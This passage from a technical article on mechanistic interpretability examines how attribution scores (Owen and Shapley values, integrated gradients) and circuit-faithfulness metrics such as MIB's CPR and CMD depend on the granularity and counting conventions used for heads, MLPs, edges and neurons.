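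The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, makes the levels consistent by fixing the shares between groups first and then dividing each group's share among its members. It uses only the random orders in which the members of each group come one directly after another. For the three redundant units, with two of them in a group, the group and the third unit get 3 each, and the group's members get 1.5 each. In the larger case, the attention block and the MLP get 50 per cent each, and each head gets about 4 per cent.

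With Owen values, the scores of a layer's heads always add up to the score of the group. But three identical units now have scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 solely because of how they are grouped. A researcher could group heads by layer, type or apparent role, and could get a different answer each time. The Owen value is useful when there is an independent reason for the groups, but in a comparison of how much attention and MLPs matter, choosing the groups already decides part of the answer.

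### Shapley values for experts and heads

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ components requires $2^n$ different patches, so researchers approximate them for large models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each have eight experts in place of one MLP and use two of them for each token. They removed experts in random order and measured performance on nine tasks, including addition and naming capital cities.

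They based their estimates on 1,000 of the 256! possible orders and stored the model's parameters at a reduced precision of 4 bits to save time, but the calculation still took almost nine days on one graphics processor. One expert in the first layer stood out on every type of task. Removing it caused a 16 per cent drop from an average accuracy of 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

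Dixit and colleagues also used the scores from the arithmetic tasks to choose which experts to remove before testing the model on school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, and removing one high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much. The scores were therefore useful for finding important experts, but Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from individual scores which experts are redundant with each other.

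Every unit in this study is an expert, so the comparison does not mix granularities. The scores sum to the difference between the full model and a model with no experts. Attention stays in place, so the results do not show how an expert compares with an attention head.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applied Shapley values to heads, with much stronger approximations. The scores include only the terms for single heads and for pairs in the same layer. In the first layer of GPT-2, a three-way term was about −5.4, while the pair terms were between 5.4 and 6.2. The calculation therefore drops terms about as large as those it keeps, and the scores no longer have to sum to the total effect.

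These scores also do not measure effects on the output. For each head, Bouchaffra recorded which positions received the most attention in 500 examples, and the value of a group of heads is the entropy (the variety) of these records. In BERT, another language model, the terms for pairs were nearly all 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, and the calculation gives this value for any two heads that each have a different record for every example. The result may reflect the number of examples more than the heads.

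When Bouchaffra removed the 20 per cent of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing the same share of heads at random raised it to about 38.0. When fewer than about 12 per cent of the heads were removed, random choice sometimes raised perplexity less than choosing by score.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a complete attribution may be no help at all in predicting what would happen if one feature changed slightly. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have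 both properties.

A model with one feature shows the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, and compare two functions:

- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 2.
- The second rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 at 2.

Both outputs change by 1 in total, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But near the input, raising the feature increases the first output and decreases the second.

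Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. For any score and any behaviour in a region near the input, they construct a model that has both. So no test based on the scores can guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its worst rate of false alarms, which means none is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside that region and that the models can represent piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

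A worst case could be rare, so they also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

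Activation patching usually measures the effect of a large change rather than a slight one, and its two runs serve as the baseline and the input. With only one component, a complete score equals the effect of patching it, so the theorem is not a problem. The theorem matters more when a researcher uses the scores to choose which component to adjust slightly, for example to steer the model's behaviour.

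With several components, patching has a similar problem. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 0.5 to each input of an AND gate and to each input of an OR gate. No test based on those scores can determine whether denoising one input would have an effect of 0, as in the AND gate, or 1, as in the OR gate. Running the patch measures that effect directly. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly, though this can take a lot of compute. They calculate that reliably detecting a sensitivity with ten features could take about 20,000 evaluations.

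They also call for methods that optimize for the task itself. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this by training scores to rank components so that the model performs well when only the highest-ranked ones keep their original activations. The theorem does not apply to these scores, because they are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a component with twice the score of another does not necessarily have twice the effect.

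## How can circuits built from units of different sizes be compared?

A researcher can measure how much of the behaviour a chosen set of components preserves, instead of scoring each component separately. This measures the components' joint effect directly, which avoids adding up separate effects. But a larger set usually preserves more of the behaviour, so comparing a circuit of heads with a circuit of neurons requires a common measure of both size and behaviour.

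### Faithfulness

To test a circuit, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its corrupted value.

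The formula resembles recovery, but the circuit's components recompute from whatever inputs they receive, unlike in denoising. The table applies the test to the earlier linear example, assuming the embeddings stay clean.

| Components in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 0.25 |
| MLP | 0 | 0 |
| Head A and the MLP | 6 | 0.75 |
| Head A, head B and the MLP | 7 | 0.875 |
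| All four components | 8 | 1 |

Denoising the MLP alone gave a recovery of 0.5, but a circuit containing only the MLP has a faithfulness of 0 because the MLP now receives head A's corrupted output. Head A's score falls from 0.75 to 0.25 because the MLP no longer responds to it. Faithfulness therefore excludes any effect of a component that depends on earlier or later components outside the circuit.

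A circuit can also be made of edges, the connections between components (called nodes in this literature). An edge circuit could include the connection from A to the MLP but leave out A's direct connection to the output.

### The weighted edge count

To put nodes, edges and neurons on one scale, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of a node's neurons, each edge counts in proportion:

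$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. A node with 20 outgoing edges costs 20, and one of those edges costs 1. If the node has 768 neurons, one neuron costs 20/768, or about 0.026. "Neuron" here means any single dimension of a component's output, so it is not necessarily a hidden unit of an MLP. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

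When a node's size is measured by its outgoing edges, it depends heavily on the node's depth. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 145 outgoing edges, because the MLP in the same layer, the 13 components in each of the 11 later layers, and the final output can all read from it. A head in the last layer has only two. The first head therefore counts as over 70 times as large as the second, although both have the same number of dimensions and weights.

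Mueller and colleagues then measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's edges, and summarize the curve with two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds at size $k$. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for methods that find components which promote the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the full model, including any components that work against the answer.

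### Why node circuits score worse than edge circuits

The table gives Mueller and colleagues' CMD results for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task with the two names. Lower is better.

| Method | CMD |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching on edges, average activations as replacements | 0.29 |
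| Attribution patching on edges, corrupted activations as replacements | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 |

A score of 0.38 is poor. A method whose circuits restored nothing at any size up to 20 per cent, and everything at 50 per cent, would do slightly better, at 0.35. Node circuits also did worse than edge circuits on all ten other combinations of model and task where the benchmark tested attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because including a node means including many edges, so a node circuit can't be as sparse as an edge circuit.

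When a circuit is built from whole components, part of its edge count comes only from the counting rule, which includes every outgoing edge of each component. Suppose a circuit keeps the embedding and 20 heads spread evenly over GPT-2 small's layers. Together they have about 1,627 outgoing edges, or 14 per cent of the model's 11,611 (counting one edge for each pair of components that can communicate). Most of these edges lead to components outside the circuit, which keep their corrupted outputs whatever they receive. Only edges within the circuit or to the final output can have any effect, and there are at most 231 of them, or 2 per cent of the model's edges.

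On the benchmark's grid of sizes, a method that restored everything with this circuit and nothing with any smaller one would have a CMD of 0.15, or 0.01 if only the working edges counted. The counting rule changes the CMD by about 0.14 in this invented case, while the actual gap between node and edge attribution patching is 0.35.

The quality of the scores explains another part of the gap. Integrated gradients improved the node result from 0.38 to 0.27 under the same counting rule, but didn't change the edge result. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured the probability that a method ranks an edge from this circuit above one from outside it, a measure that doesn't depend on circuit size. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73, and the node version scored 0.30 without integrated gradients and 0.62 with them.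 This comparison still somewhat favours the edge method, because a node's score can't distinguish between its edges.

The published results show that granularity is only one of the choices that matter, but not exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. Scoring edges with average activations instead of corrupted ones raised CMD from 0.03 to 0.29, most of the way to the node result. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test also uses corrupted activations.

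### What the area scores reward

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can make up for low values at others. The area is also calculated on a linear scale of circuit size, even though the ten sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, so large circuits dominate it.

The grid of circuit sizes gives the circuit with half of the model's edges 40 per cent of the weight in the score, and the full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, another 25 per cent. The four circuits with at most 1 per cent of the edges together get 1.4 per cent. A random ordering of edges has a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness stays near 0 up to half of the model and then rises to 1. Its CMD is 0.75, the same value that random edges scored in GPT-2 small.

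Faithfulness exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. In the earlier example of two heads that add 4 and subtract 3, the first head alone has a faithfulness of 4. A method with a faithfulness of 3 at half of the edges and 0 at every smaller size could have a CPR of 1.45, which is higher than the CPR of 1 for a method that reproduced the full model perfectly at every size.

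Real scores can be much higher. The baseline that Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to improve in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* had a CPR of 5.6 on the names task in Gemma 2 2B. They also explain that CPR and CMD use different circuits, because the benchmark ranks edges by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD.

The rule for choosing edges matters even when the edge scores and circuit size stay the same. Nikankin and colleagues filled a fixed share of each circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores, then chose the rest by absolute score. This lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on the validation data for GPT-2 small. They also used an exact optimization method to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals were well above those from the usual greedy search, but faithfulness hardly improved, which they attribute to inaccurate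 edge scores. Interactions between components could also explain it.

### One ordering for every size

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses the single ranking it learns for circuits of every size. Each component has one score, which starts at 0, and training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, and a pair of prompts.
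2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $s_i$ is its score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights sum to $k$.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, mixing a share $\alpha_i$ of each component's own output with a share $1 - \alpha_i$ of its corrupted output.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

Suppose four components have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. With a budget of 2, their weights are about 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. Increasing the budget to 3 raises them to about 0.99, 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The order stays the same, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. For the final test, the researcher keeps the top $k$ components completely and replaces the others.

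A single ranking of components can't always give the best circuit at every size. If one component restores 0.3 of the behaviour alone, and two others restore all of it, but only together, then the best circuit of size 1 is not part of the best circuit of size 2. This may be uncommon in practice, because Arora and colleagues found that two other methods, which learn a separate circuit for each size, also produced nearly nested circuits.

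On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution with edges had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method is clearly very good at finding components that promote the right answer, which is what its training rewards. But this doesn't mean the circuits behave like the model. If faithfulness averages 5.6 over all sizes, the average distance of faithfulness from 1 must be at least 4.6, so the same circuits would have a far worse CMD than random edges.

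Arora and colleagues also propose a score called compactness, which replaces the logit difference with accuracy. At each size, they count how often the circuit gives the clean prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. If this share is $a_i$ for a circuit of $k_i$ components, then

$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1}\sum_i (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\,\frac{a_i + a_{i+1}}{2}$$

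Compactness can't exceed 1, and it gives each tenfold increase in circuit size the same weight. If sizes range from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model, the last doubling, from 50 to 100 per cent, gets 10 per cent of the weight in compactness but half the weight in CPR. Like other measures that count changed answers, however, compactness can miss partial effects.

Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR for all five kinds of unit tested: nodes, edges, MLP neurons, neurons together with heads, and sparse autoencoder features. Its compactness was higher than that of integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly lower for others. Choosing small budgets more often during training raised its compactness above that of integrated gradients but reduced its CPR somewhat.

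These results show that the method works at every granularity, but not which granularity gives the smallest circuits. Arora and colleagues measure circuit size as a share of the units of each kind. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,057 nodes and 458,752 MLP neurons, so a circuit with 0.1 per cent of the units has one node or about 459 neurons, at every token position.

The weaker gradient methods ranked MLPs differently from Matryoshka attribution but ranked heads similarly, so the choice of method affected the ranking of MLPs, the larger units, more than that of heads.

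### Free edges and inflated accuracy

A researcher could also keep all of a node's outgoing edges without counting them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much this can flatter a circuit. They distinguish two tests:

- Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected.
- Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge.

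Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must repeat the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control condition that followed natural frequencies. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a search that removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They ran it three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

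Both tests were run on the core, the edges that the search had selected in all five conditions. Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test and from 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it was about 0.97, compared with about 0.12 at the edge level.

The 85-point figure applies to a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The complete circuits in the four larger models already averaged 0.88 to 0.96 in edge-level accuracy, so the source-level test could add at most 12 points. That test is most misleading for circuits that lack important connections, because it puts those connections back.

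The benchmark's rule counts all of a node's outgoing edges, which makes node circuits look large, while the source-level test keeps those edges without counting them, which makes node circuits look small and faithful. A comparison with edge circuits is misleading if it takes faithfulness from the source-level test and size from the number of selected edges.

### Different circuits that work alike

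The 75 circuits also show that a circuit's size and faithfulness do not determine which edges it contains. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37 per cent of their combined edges. Even three searches on the same band agreed on only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges. Yet a circuit's accuracy on the data from another search of the same band was within 2 per cent of its accuracy on its own data.

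The differences between the circuits for rare and common words may not reflect separate mechanisms. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently larger than those for common words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1 per cent on common words, while circuits for common words had an accuracy of only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. To test whether each band had its own mechanism, Makou and colleagues added the edges unique to one band to the core. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band itself. The unique edges had an accuracy of 0 on their own, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them appeared in all three searches.

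In models above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. In these models, swapping the residual state at the final position between bands also transferred the intended answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized answer. In the six models where they had first confirmed that the mechanisms were separate, edges specific to one mechanism did not help the other. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits transferred broadly between bands, but circuits for rare words were no longer systematically larger.

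The main result for copying has two limits. A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for a circuit's own band, but it disappeared when activations were replaced with zeros. The search also made one decision per edge for all token positions, so it could not detect bands that use the same edge at different positions.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that can search for circuits of nodes or neurons. They compared the two kinds of circuit on the names task in Llama 3.2 1B, using integrated gradients to choose which 70 per cent of the units to keep in each.

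| Level | Units kept | Faithfulness, corrupted activations outside | Faithfulness, zeros outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Neuron | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The two circuits are equally faithful when activations outside them are replaced with corrupted ones, but the node circuit is more faithful when they are replaced with zeros. This difference of 0.11 comes from one model and one random seed. The difference was much larger with plain attribution patching (0.22 for nodes and −0.35 for neurons). When Seth and colleagues used the same node method on six models, the score with zeros also ranged from 0.24 to 1.00, so the result is weak evidence that neurons make worse circuits.

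Circuit size here is the share of units kept, which depends on what counts as a neuron. The total of 1,179,648 matches 2,048 output dimensions for each of the model's 512 heads, plus 8,192 hidden units for each of its 16 MLPs. Attention therefore accounts for 89 per cent of the "neurons". Counting each head's 64 internal dimensions instead would reduce attention's share to 20 per cent, so keeping 70 per cent of the units could mean something quite different.

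*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found much smaller circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The paper measured size as a raw count, treating the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

Circuits made of an MLP's hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of its output dimensions. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which makes individual activations more likely to carry distinct features. The output matrix then spreads each neuron's contribution over many output dimensions. Keeping one neuron can therefore add one unit to a circuit measured in hidden activations, but thousands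 to one measured in output dimensions. The benchmark's example of a neuron counted as 0.026 uses output dimensions, which gave the larger circuits.

Two other counting conventions keep the figure of 200 small. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads still compute but are not counted. The count also leaves out connections. A circuit built from edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. That is more than eight times the number of edges between all the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, though the model studied here is much larger. The claim that the behaviour is sparse therefore applies to neurons but does not extend to edges.

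The comparison with sparse autoencoders involves a similar choice. A sparse autoencoder does not reconstruct activations perfectly, and Arora and colleagues allowed the remaining error to enter a circuit as a single node. That node counts the same as one neuron or feature, even though the error is a whole vector.

### Separate sizes for separate units

One alternative is to report a circuit's size at several levels of granularity. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) use a single training run to learn which attention blocks, MLPs, heads and neurons to remove. Removing a larger unit also removes everything inside it. On the names task in GPT-2 small, they removed 76 per cent of heads, 50 per cent of MLPs and 74 per cent of the neurons in the MLPs' hidden layers, and the circuit still chose the right name 96 per cent of the time.

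Removing whole MLPs eliminated half of the neurons. About 47 per cent of the hidden neurons in the remaining MLPs were also unnecessary for this level of accuracy, but a circuit made of whole MLPs would have kept them. An earlier method that removes edges eliminated only 43 per cent of heads and no MLPs at nearly the same accuracy, but its circuit's output probabilities were closer to those of the full model.

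Reporting a separate size for each kind of unit avoids having to decide how many neurons equal one head. Training still requires that decision, because the method applies a penalty for keeping each kind of unit in the circuit. Changing the relative penalties could produce a circuit with fewer heads and more neurons, or the reverse.

### What remains a convention

The relative size of two components depends on how size is measured. The table compares a head and an MLP in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small.

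| Size measure | One head | One MLP | MLP relative to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted edge count | 67 | 66 | about 1 |
| Internal activations | 64 | 3,072 | 48 |
| Weights | 196,608 | 4,718,592 | 24 |

Suppose a circuit of ten such heads and a circuit of one such MLP are equally faithful. The MLP circuit is smaller by the first two measures and larger by the last two. The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison, so no patching experiment can determine it. The number of nodes matters to someone who has to examine each component by hand, the number of edges to someone tracing how information moves, and the number of weights to someone compressing the model.

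Some comparisons do not depend on this choice. If one circuit is part of another, it is smaller by all four measures, and if it is also at least as faithful under the same replacements, it is the better circuit. This applies when unnecessary neurons are removed from an MLP that stays in the circuit. It does not apply when an MLP is replaced with a group of heads, or to two Pythia circuits that share only a third of their edges, because neither circuit contains the other.
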